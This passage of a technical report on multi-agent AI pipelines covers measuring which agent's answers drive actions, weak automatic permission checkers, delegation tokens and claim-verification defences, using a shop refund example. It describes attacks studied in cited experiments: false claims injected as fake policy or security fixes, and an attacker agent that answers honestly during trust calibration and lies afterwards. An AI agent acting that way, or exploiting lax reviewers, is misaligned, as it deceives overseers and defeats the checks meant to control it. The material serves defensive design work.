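Principal Authority stays the same because no permission changed. The Hoede-Bakker index changes with the agents' behaviour, but it can't be calculated from the access rules because it also requires $B$, which describes who follows whom. Finding $B$ for language models takes experiments with planted answers. The index also treats every combination of preferences as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a database that is usually right.

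Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, say their analysis starts "one step earlier" than the vote. They compare it with a model in which each player can have approval sets and boss sets. An approval set is a group whose consent lets the player act, and a boss set is a group that determines what the player does. Conseca resembles an approval set, while the records agent has the effect of a boss set, although no rule requires the policy agent to obey it.

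Their influence index can measure how often a player switches from the option it initially preferred to the one a group prefers. A researcher could estimate the index for the policy agent by comparing its rulings on the same cases with and without the records agent's answer.

### Reviewers that are not independent

*AuthorityLens* acknowledges that it counts every required reviewer as a separate principal, however careful or independent the reviewer is. A reviewer that approved every unauthorised action would add as much to Authority Separation as one that stopped them all, so the measure can overstate how much checking takes place. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the decisions of the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54 and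 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Human reviewers have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic later compared automatic with manual review, partly in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, automatic review did at least as well on every measure. This is compatible with the high error rates Yang and colleagues found, because a checker that approves too much can still be better than a person who approves requests without reading them.

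Even careful reviewers add little if they all miss the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this for an agent and an auditor that each miss a fault with probability $p$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the fault with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,(p-p^2).$$

When $p$ is 10 per cent, both miss 1 per cent of faults if their errors are independent and 10 per cent if their errors are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. The paper cites a test in which nine language-model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both would miss about 5 per cent of faults.

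A reviewer can also lose its independence by seeing an earlier verdict. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models a reviewer that copies the verdict shown to it with some probability and otherwise uses its own judgement. If it copies half the time and its own judgement is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it endorses a wrong verdict with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 per cent.

Reviewers that use different models and never see each other's verdicts can still depend on the same hub agent. Suppose the shop adds a reviewer that must approve every refund, and this reviewer asks the records agent for the delivery date. Authority Separation for refunds rises from 2 to 3, and the policy and payment agents' scores fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The records agent still scores zero. If it gives the reviewer the same date, 1 April, the reviewer approves the refund even though only one of the four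 agents has looked at the order.

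## How permission passes along a chain of agents

*AuthorityLens* counts the agents that must take part in an action, but it doesn't trace how each agent got its permission. Agents in a pipeline often act for someone else. For example, the payment agent sends money because a customer asked for it, even though the customer has no access to the shop's account.

### The confused deputy

An agent that acts for others can misuse its permission without breaking a rule. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let the company's compiler write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it replaced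 the billing records with debugging notes.

The compiler had permission from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and permits its use. A user who wanted debugging notes would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

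The payment agent is in a similar position, because it uses its own permission on behalf of customers who have none. If customers could get someone else's order refunded by typing its number, giving them capabilities for their own orders would solve the problem. But capabilities would not have stopped the coffee machine refund, because the customer named the right order and was entitled to ask about it, and a capability doesn't guarantee that a delivery date is correct.

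### Least privilege and separation of privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. Under least privilege, each program has only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to audit if someone misuses a permission. Under separation of privilege, an action requires two keys held by different parties, as opening a bank's safe-deposit box does.

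The refund pipeline follows both principles. The records agent can only read data, and a refund needs both a ruling from the policy agent and a payment from the payment agent. But the records agent can't answer questions without read access, and a single wrong date was enough to produce both the ruling and the payment.

Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, fits the problem better. The principle is to minimise the parts of a system that all users depend on, because every user has to be satisfied that those parts work. The records agent is such a part. Where there is a choice, Saltzer and Schroeder prefer to give each user a separate copy, so that a user who distrusts it can replace it. In the shop, each agent would then look up orders itself.

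### How one token becomes another

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for sharing access without sharing passwords. For instance, a traveller can use it to let a calendar application read bookings held by an airline. An authorization server issues the application a token, and the application presents the token to the airline. In OAuth, each entry in a token is called a claim.

The basic standard covers one such handover. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, extend it to services that call other services. An exchange has four steps:

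1. A program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party for whom it is making the request. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. It can also state where it wants to use the new token and for what.
2. The server checks the tokens against its own policy. The subject token may include a "may_act" claim that names a party allowed to act for the subject.
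3. The server issues a new token, usually with a time limit.
4. The program presents the new token to the next service.

The new token can permit either impersonation or delegation. For impersonation, it identifies only the subject, so the next service can't detect that another program is using it. For delegation, it also identifies the actor. A program that sends only a subject token can get only an impersonation token. If it also sends an actor token, the server can issue either kind.

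Accountability depends on this choice, because if the payment agent impersonated customers, the payment log would appear to show customers refunding themselves. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, warns that using OAuth 2.0 unchanged pushes developers towards impersonation or keys that permit far too much.

### A refund, token by token

Suppose the customer signs in and asks for a refund, and the intake agent opens a case and hands it to the payment agent. With delegation at each step, the process uses three tokens:

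| Token | Who presents it | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent | Customer | – | – | Authorization server |
| 2 | Intake agent | Customer | Intake agent | – | Payment agent |
| 3 | Payment agent | Customer | Payment agent | Intake agent | Payment service |

The intake agent exchanges token 1, together with a token for its own identity, for token 2. It sends token 2 to the payment agent with the case. The payment agent then exchanges token 2 in the same way for token 3. Without its issuer and expiry time, token 3 looks like this:

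```
{
  "sub": "customer",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "intake-agent" }
  }
}
```

The nested "act" claims form a history, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. The payment service checks that the token is valid for it, that the token covers refunds and that the payment agent may pay them. It must not consider the intake agent, because under the standard earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". If the shop learned that its intake agent was faulty, the payment service could not refuse a refund on the ground that the agent appeared in the history. An auditor could still use the history later to find the refunds the faulty agent had handled.

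The standard is looser about narrowing and revocation. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting what a token covers and how long it lasts, but they don't require each new token to permit less than the one before. An exchange also doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. If the shop revoked token 1, token 3 might keep working until it expired, unless the shop had built its own way to pass on the revocation.

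### Why the records agent is missing

Token 3 lists neither the policy agent nor the records agent. The policy agent's absence matters little if the payment service separately requires that agent's ruling, because the case file then shows who made the decision. No comparable requirement exists for the records agent. The policy agent only asked it a question, without handing it the refund, so it never became an actor.

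The shop could also use a token for the question. The policy agent could obtain one that lets the records agent read this customer's orders. The token would list the customer as its subject, the records agent as its current actor and the policy agent as its earlier actor. But the records agent would use this token only to query the database. It would send the delivery date back to the policy agent as ordinary text, and token 3 would contain no record of the look-up.

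An auditor could match the two tokens by case number and see that the records agent read the order before the payment. That would show that the records agent was allowed to read the order, but not which date it gave or whether the policy agent used that date.

The consultation graph of the refund pipeline has seven arrows, four of which point to the records agent. The delegation chain has one handover between agents, from intake to payment, which isn't in the graph. A complete and accurate record of delegation can therefore omit every consultation. Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal "the unit of accountability". By that definition, the records agent is accountable for reading the order but not for the refund.

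### Tokens that can only be narrowed

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that a request must meet. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design for cloud services.

Suppose the payment agent holds a macaroon for refunds of up to 500 dollars and gives one refund to a helper agent that makes bank transfers. Before passing the macaroon on, the payment agent adds two caveats: the refund must be for this order, and the helper must make it within ten minutes. The token's signature changes with each caveat:

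$$\sigma_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\text{id}),\qquad \sigma_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1},c_i).$$

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. Here $K$ is a key that only the payment service knows, id is the token's public identifier, and $c_i$ is the $i$th caveat. The 500-dollar limit is $c_1$, the order is $c_2$ and the time limit is $c_3$.

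The helper receives the identifier, the three caveats and only the last signature, $\sigma_3$. It would need $\sigma_2$ to remove the time limit, and it can't work out $\sigma_2$ from $\sigma_3$. It can add a fourth caveat, because that requires only $\sigma_3$ as the key. The payment service starts from $K$, recalculates the chain and checks that the result matches the signature it received. It then checks every caveat against the request.

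| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the new token | The authorization server | Whoever holds the old one |
| Whether it can permit more than the old one | Yes, if the server's policy allows it | No |
| Whether it lists earlier actors | Yes, if the server records them | Not automatically |
| How revocation reaches it | Depends on the implementation | Short life, or a required fresh check |

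Macaroons thus enforce least privilege along a chain better than token exchange does, but they record less of the chain's history. A caveat contains a condition and need not identify the agent that added it. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it, unless its caveats restrict who may do so. In the basic design, only the issuing service can verify a macaroon.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as a service that checks for revoked tokens. Before issuing a refund, a shop's payment service could require proof from the delivery company that the goods arrived within the last thirty days. The company would have had 1 March on file for the coffee machine, so it would not have supplied the proof. But if the shop let the records agent supply the proof, the agent could certify 1 April and the payment would go ahead, although the shop would have a better record of where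 the date came from.

### Proposals for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and its extension OpenID Connect, which identifies users. In its design, the user signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one describing the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a wider system in which agents bid for tasks, sign contracts and build reputations. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible person, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act.

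| Proposal | Narrowing | Accountability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The user sets limits, and a second agent confirms that its work stays within them | The token links the agent to the user and can include an address for logs | An expiry time or an address for checking revocation |
| Tomašev and colleagues | An agent passes on only the access that the sub-task needs | Each agent answers for the work of those it hires | Automatic, along the whole chain, if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious |
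| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* | A credential gives one agent a listed permission for a set period | A record names the agent's human owner | Expiry, or earlier if the agent misbehaves |

South and colleagues would let users describe limits in ordinary language, which a language model would turn into exact rules for the user to approve. They recommend basing the rules mainly on which files, data and tools an agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce such rules even when someone has tricked the agent. These rules protect well against an agent that exceeds its access, but the records agent stayed within its access, so they would not have affected it. The design also has drawbacks, including repeated sign-ins and a central identity provider that could track which services a user's agents visit.

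Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens based on macaroons, such as one that lets an agent read a single project folder. They also deal with liability in long chains. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A can hold B responsible for C's failure, and B must seek compensation from C. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They report no working system or experiment, and offer their additions to existing protocols only as illustrations.

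Two other proposals focus on the chain itself. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contract and adds rules for chains of agents to a system's existing access policies without rewriting them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard ways to identify agents and validate chains of delegation.

### Standards in progress

*AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no production-ready standard could trace permission through several agents back to a person so that every service along the chain could verify it. Token exchange can record such a chain, but it does not specify how services should preserve and check it.

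Engineers have proposed ways to fill this gap at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. This draft dates from June and expires on 17 December 2026 unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token, but that version expired on 1 November. Both are individual submissions, which carry no endorsement from the IETF.

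The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage and has not yet set requirements for narrowing, accountability or revocation. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke their keys. It also asked about auditing and non-repudiation, which means that a party can't later deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session held in November. NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting new ones.

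### Whether the proposals record advice

Under South and colleagues' rules, an agent that works for another agent returns a receipt listing the actions it took and the resources it used, which comes close to recording advice. A receipt from the records agent could show that the agent had opened the filter's row, which would help an investigator find the mistake. But the receipt would not show that the policy agent had relied on the result.

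In one of their examples, a doctor uses an agent to suggest diagnoses, but the agent can read only text and the patient's file includes a video assessment. The agent adds a standard warning that it did not use all the available information, and the doctor overlooks it. South and colleagues propose that the agent's credential should state its limits, so that the medical system could call for a human review. This would work for a limit known in advance. A list of limits would not have helped with the records agent, because it could read the right row but read the wrong one.

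A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for information its chatbot had given a customer, although the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. A company can therefore be legally responsible for advice even when there is no permission to trace. But the tribunal held the company responsible as a whole, so the case doesn't show how to find which agent in a pipeline supplied a wrong fact.

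The proposal from Tomašev and colleagues could cover the records agent if the shop treated every question as a delegated task. The permanent record of "who delegated what to whom" would then include the look-up, and the policy agent would have to verify the date before using it. However, contracts and checks take time and money, so Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, predictable, unimportant tasks. A delivery-date look-up is short and usually predictable, so a designer who judged its importance by the size of the task would probably exempt it, even though the refund depends on the answer.

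## Ways to keep advice separate from permission

A designer who first measures which answers determine the final action can notice a small look-up that has a large effect. The combination of the four steps below is this report's own proposal. The experiments described in this section tested parts of the design separately, but none tested the whole.

| Step | What it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
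| 1. Log consultations, then alter answers in test runs | An influential adviser goes unnoticed | Tested on small teams |
| 2. Treat answers as claims with a source, and make the permission check read the original record | A wrong answer works as an approval | Claim labels tested; reading the record proposed here |
| 3. Require a second source that does not depend on the hub | One mistake decides a costly action | Indirect |
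| 4. Give heavily consulted agents few permissions, and stored facts an expiry date | An adviser acts on its own mistake, or an old error returns | Proposed here |

### Finding the influential agent

The shop first logs each question, the answer and the record behind it. It can then quickly shortlist hubs by in-degree, the number of other agents that consult each one, but not all hubs will have influence. To find out which do, the shop replays old cases in a test copy that can't send money, alters one agent's answer and counts how often the final action changes.

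Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, defined a measure of this kind. For agent $i$ and one question, it is

$$\text{CAPE}_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y^{\text{altered}}\neq y^{\text{original}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average over many questions is the agent's influence. A shop should compare the actions themselves, because a change from one wrong payment to another is also influence. It should also skip the researchers' score for whole networks, which divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links and so plays down hubs.

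The shop has to alter the records agent's answer enough to change the correct decision. If it moves the coffee machine's delivery date from 1 March to 5 March, the return is still late, so an unchanged ruling doesn't show whether the policy agent used the date. Moving the date to 1 April puts the return within the deadline, so the ruling should change if the policy agent uses the date. The shop also needs a baseline, because language models sometimes give different results on identical input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action changes in 184 of 200 cases when the shop alters the date and in 6 of 200 when it replays the cases unaltered. The records agent's influence is then 92 − 3 = 89 percentage points.

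Withholding an agent's answer tests whether the pipeline can work without that agent, while altering the answer tests whether the other agents believe that agent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, groups together methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event and re-run what follows. But Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting an agent measures the value of its presence, not of its message, and that more runs do not remove the difference. For example, a policy agent that receives no date may halt the case even if it would have checked any date it did receive.

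Chen, Sun and colleagues reset a team of agents to one point in its log, swap a single message and re-run only the later steps. On a team of two agents, they ranked alternative messages by re-running each one four times. This ranking correlated at 0.69 with one based on sixteen re-runs, close to the 0.73 between two sixteen-run rankings. A model trained to predict the effects reached only 0.29. The method works only if the log contains everything that affects later steps. If an agent keeps private notes, or the order database has changed since the original run, the replay doesn't match the original conditions.

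Asking the policy agent to explain its ruling would take less effort but be less reliable. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, interrupted debating agents that had just read each other's messages and forced them to answer before they wrote any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one in 49 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 35 per cent for agents that changed their answer without reading anyone else's. Agents may therefore write much of their logged reasoning after making the decision it appears to explain.

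### Answers as claims with a source

Once the shop knows that the records agent has influence, it can change the format of the agent's answers. Instead of "1 April", the agent would return the date, the item and order line it read, and when it read them, marked as unconfirmed. The format would have no field for approval. Ordinary code could then compare the item in the answer with the one in the refund case. In the original error, the answer would have contained a filter when the refund case was for a coffee machine, so the code would have stopped the case.

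Xie and colleagues built and tested a more general system of this kind. Their software sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares them with claims it has already confirmed.

| Label | Relation to confirmed claims | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green (confirmed) | Follows from them | The claim goes through |
| Red (contradicted) | Conflicts with them | The message goes back to its sender with the evidence, for rewriting |
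| Yellow (uncertain) | Neither | Depends on the setting |

The fast setting passes yellow claims on with a warning. The middle setting verifies them only if they come from a hub, and the strict setting verifies all of them. Verification combines a knowledge base search with a language model's judgement. The layer limits the number of rewrites, then drops any claim that is still red, so a sender can't hold up the work forever.

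Xie and colleagues tested the layer on one chain (MetaGPT), one mesh (AutoGen) and one star (LangGraph). The agents did data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. The researchers inserted a false claim that was stated plainly, presented as company policy, or presented as an urgent security fix. They compared the layer with agents that reviewed their own messages, a guard (AGrail) that replaced whole messages it classified as unsafe, and a guard that controlled which agent could act next.

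| Defence | Final result free of the claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

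The two guards mostly kept out the false claim by preventing the team from finishing. The layer let most teams finish, and the middle setting was almost as effective as the strict one while using about half the tokens.

These are averages, though, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 89%" is not a minimum for every pipeline. The results for claims presented as company policy show how much the framework matters. Each cell gives the share of runs free of the claim, then the tokens per good result:

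| Framework | Fast | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 85.0%, 16,000 | 88.3%, 23,200 | 95.0%, 49,600 |
| AutoGen (mesh) | 96.7%, 30,000 | 95.0%, 30,100 | 100%, 77,800 |
| LangGraph (star) | 58.3%, 14,400 | 85.8%, 38,300 | 85.0%, 37,900 |

In the star, checking only hubs made a large difference and protected as well as checking everything. It also added as much overhead, probably because so many claims pass through the supervisor. In the mesh, checking only hubs added the same overhead as the fast setting and did no better, which suggests that it found few hubs to check. The lower average overhead therefore comes from the chain and the mesh. No setting kept more than 76.7 per cent of star runs free of the fake security fix, so some of those failures have a cause that more verification didn't address.

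The layer has to block claims as well as label them. When Xie and colleagues stopped it from blocking and returning claims, only 3.1 per cent of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence, and the layer still used nearly 35,000 tokens. When they removed the step that splits text into single claims, 40 per cent stayed clean, with large differences between runs.

The small model that assigned the labels was right 71.2 per cent of the time on a set of claims checked by people. It wrongly labelled 2.3 per cent of unsupported claims green, compared with 20.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. A larger version made no such mistakes and was faster. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, which would be too few to tell how rare these mistakes are.

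In the refund pipeline, the wrong delivery date would probably be yellow, since there would be no confirmed claim about the coffee machine yet. The fast setting would pass it on with a warning. The middle setting might do the same, because the records agent doesn't fit Xie and colleagues' definition of hubs as agents that combine, summarise or decide. The shop would have to put the records agent on the list because of its measured influence. The verifier would also need access to the order database, since a general knowledge base contains no delivery dates.

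### A permission check that reads the record

Even when a claim is well labelled, the payment still depends on what an agent wrote. The stronger half of step 2, which is proposed here and untested, removes the agent's answer from the permission check. Before paying, the payment service looks up the coffee machine by its item number, finds the date, 1 March, and applies the thirty-day limit in ordinary code. The records agent can still help the policy agent understand the case, but its answer can't authorise the payment.

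The payment service needs read access to orders for this, which gives one more part of the system access to customer data. A narrowed token can limit that access to the relevant order. The shop also has to write the rule as code and update it whenever the policy changes.

The check works only for facts that exist in a record. If the policy agent asks whether a customer had a good reason for returning the machine late, the payment service has no record to check. The shop can require the customer's own message to accompany the summary, or send expensive cases to a person, but it can't remove the adviser's influence entirely.

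### A second source that doesn't ask the hub

For costly or irreversible actions, step 3 requires confirmation from a source that has not seen the hub's answer. It could be the delivery company's tracking record or a separate query written in ordinary code. Several agents that have talked to each other are a poor substitute. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters three agents are worth from the correlation $\rho$ between their being right or wrong on the same questions:

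$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

If the agents are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and the three count as one voter. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, three agents that debated for twelve rounds counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while agents that reconsidered for just as long without communicating counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Shorter debates raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The experiment used three small open models, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. As a remedy, the second source should commit to an answer before it sees the hub's.

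Even agents that never communicate can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, such pairs would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they guessed at random. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) puts the actual figure at about 60 per cent. Accurate models had more errors in common than weak ones, so using better models for both the records agent and its checker could reduce their mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

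Models can share errors more often in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. These tests measured knowledge, and two models may be less likely to misread the same database row. The results still support checking a different kind of source, such as a tracking record, rather than asking a second model.

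### Telling agents whom to trust

Designers of a pipeline with several advisers could keep them all but give the unreliable ones less weight. In the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, that means lowering $w_{ij}$, the weight agent $i$ gives agent $j$, when agent $j$ is unreliable. Abedini and colleagues did this by scoring each agent's first answers to questions with known answers. They attached the score to the agent's messages and told the agents reading them to follow highly trusted agents over a simple majority.

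They compared three ways of setting the scores. In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten questions and its score is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.64. In the random version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the system updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The combined version starts with a warm-up and continues with random updates. The table gives the share of agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker answers honestly during the warm-up and lies afterwards.

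| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Random | Warm-up, attacker waits | Combined, attacker waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

The scores usually helped a great deal against a constant liar, though random updates made MiniMax slightly worse. When an agent waited before attacking, a fixed score was far worse than no defence, because the readers had orders to follow the agent even after it stopped deserving trust. Continuing to update the score undid much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

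Such labels do affect which answer a model favors. When Batra and colleagues described a source as having a strong record instead of a poor one, the odds that a model favored the source's answer over its own rose by a factor of 1.8, 2.4 or 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the source a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 or 2.2.

But trust scores suit the records agent badly. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, it has an 82 per cent chance of answering all ten warm-up questions correctly and getting a perfect score. Its occasional mistakes would then arrive with a recommendation. The equation also predicts that trust weights do nothing when an agent hears only one source. If a stubborn hub leads a group of $N$ agents, its share of the group's average opinion is

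$$r_{\text{hub}}=\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the weight that each worker's settled opinion gives to what it hears. The trust weight $w$ does not appear. In the earlier example of six agents, where $\psi$ is 0.5, the hub would therefore keep its 58 per cent share whatever its score. In a fully linked group, cutting the liar's weight from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower its share from 31 to 21 per cent. The published results average over all the networks, so they don't test this prediction about hubs.

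It would help to lower $\psi$, for example by telling agents to examine every claim before accepting it. But Abedini and colleagues point out that stubborn agents reach agreement less easily, and a policy agent that resists the records agent's errors may also resist its correct answers.

### Choosing links without silencing a good adviser

Cutting the records agent's links raises the same problem, since most of the information they carry is correct. Shen and colleagues measured how errors and correct answers spread among six GPT-3.5 agents. They took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. Then they took 500 that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. Thinning the network from fully linked to a chain reduced the effect of errors by up to 19 per cent. Moving from a chain to a fully linked network increased the effect of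 correct answers by 10.5 per cent. Accuracy was highest in networks with an intermediate number of links.

They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which fits Zhang and Krishnamurthy's finding that weaker attachment hurts when the favoured agents are reliable. Their program, EIB-Learner, chooses the links for each question. One neural network simulates the team as a chain, to limit errors, and another as fully linked, to spread good answers. The program blends the two results according to the question.

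With GPT-4o agents, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4 per cent on six benchmarks, against 90.0 per cent for the best earlier method and 82.2 per cent for fully linked teams. When the researchers put a malicious prompt into one agent, EIB-Learner's accuracy fell by 1.2 per cent, while simple networks lost up to 11.8 per cent. But it needs 40 to 60 training questions with known answers, and it was evaluated only with fixed roles and on standard tests. It would also have little to choose from in the refund pipeline, where only one agent has the delivery dates.

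Niu and colleagues asked whether a suitable network always exists. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, so accuracy requires at least some number of links, $k_\star$. An error spreads if each agent that holds it passes it on to more than one other on average. If every agent has $k$ links, both conditions hold when

$$k_\star\le k<\frac{1}{q\tau},$$

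where $\tau$ is the exposure each link carries and $q$ is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. For a given minimum number of links, a network in which every agent has exactly that number is the safest, so hubs can only add risk in this model.

Niu and colleagues worked through an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, each agent needs 16 links. With $\tau=0.12$, the upper limit depends on how easily agents adopt errors:

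| Chance of adoption, $q$ | Upper limit on links | Usable range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31, the maximum |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

Checking claims before passing them on lowers $q$, so step 2 can make an unsafe, well-connected network safe. The limit is not sharp, however. In simulations with 16 links and $q=2/3$, where no network meets it, the error reached at least seven agents in only 27 per cent of runs.

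The calculation assumes that neighbours' answers are independent. If sixteen neighbours all asked the records agent, they supply only one independent answer, and adding links among them would not make it more accurate. The upper limit also does not protect a pipeline without loops, such as the refund pipeline. The useful new link there runs from the payment service to the order record, and the records agent can keep all its existing links.

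### Few permissions and facts that expire

Step 4 covers what a hub can do by itself and how long its answers last. The refund pipeline already gives the records agent read access only. If the shop let it pay small refunds to save time, a misread row would lead to a payment without going through another agent. The proposed rule is that the more an agent's answers influence others, the fewer actions it may take alone. This slows the pipeline somewhat, because the best-informed agent always has to hand its cases to another agent.

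An expiry date limits how long a stored claim, such as AI Village's imaginary mailing list, can circulate unchecked. In the shop, a customer's address might expire after a month. A delivery date doesn't change, but the shop's copy could be wrong, so the copy could expire when the case closes. After that, an agent would have to read the order again. Asking the records agent or copying the date from another agent's notes would not renew it.

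Shorter expiry times require more database queries, but longer ones let errors remain for longer. None of the experiments described here measured which interval works best. When a recorded claim turns out to be false, the shop should also delete it from the shared notes rather than just mark it as false, because agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected.

### The redesigned refund pipeline in numbers

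The following numbers are invented. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests, and the records agent gives a wrong date for 20 of them (2 per cent). Assume that every wrong date leads to a wrong payment unless a check catches it, and that checking against the order record catches 90 per cent of wrong dates.

| Arrangement | Wrong dates caught | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 20 |
| The check reads the order itself | 18 | 2 |
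| The same check reads the records agent's answer | 0 | 20 |
| A checking model reads the order but repeats half of the misreadings | 9 | 11 |
| No records agent; the shop uses customers' dates, 10% of them wrong | – | 100 |

The check that reads the records agent's answer compares 1 April with 1 April, so it approves every time. It takes as long as the good check and looks the same in a list of safeguards. The checking model repeats 10 of the 20 misreadings and misses those, but it catches nine of the other 10. The last row shows that without the records agent, a reliable hub, the shop makes five times as many mistakes as it did with no check at all.

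Checks also delay correct refunds. If the check wrongly stops 1 per cent of the 980 requests with correct dates, about 10 customers must wait for a person to review their case. A run with Xie and colleagues' layer took two or three minutes, which would hardly matter for a refund that takes days to reach a bank account but would matter in a pipeline that has to answer within seconds. The layer can also examine logs afterwards without slowing anything down, but by then the refund has already been paid.

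The shop can save most of the cost by checking only large refunds. Suppose 200 of the requests average 400 dollars, the other 800 average 25 dollars, and wrong dates are equally common in both groups.

| Refunds checked | Number of checks | Money wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $2,000 |
| Large ones only | 200 | $560 |
| All | 1,000 | $200 |

A fifth of the checks gives four-fifths of the saving. But the 16 wrong dates among the small refunds all go through, and the shop would not notice if the records agent's error rate on them rose. Checking 50 small refunds at random in every 1,000 requests would catch about one wrong date. That would save little money, but it would reveal a large increase in errors within a few thousand requests.
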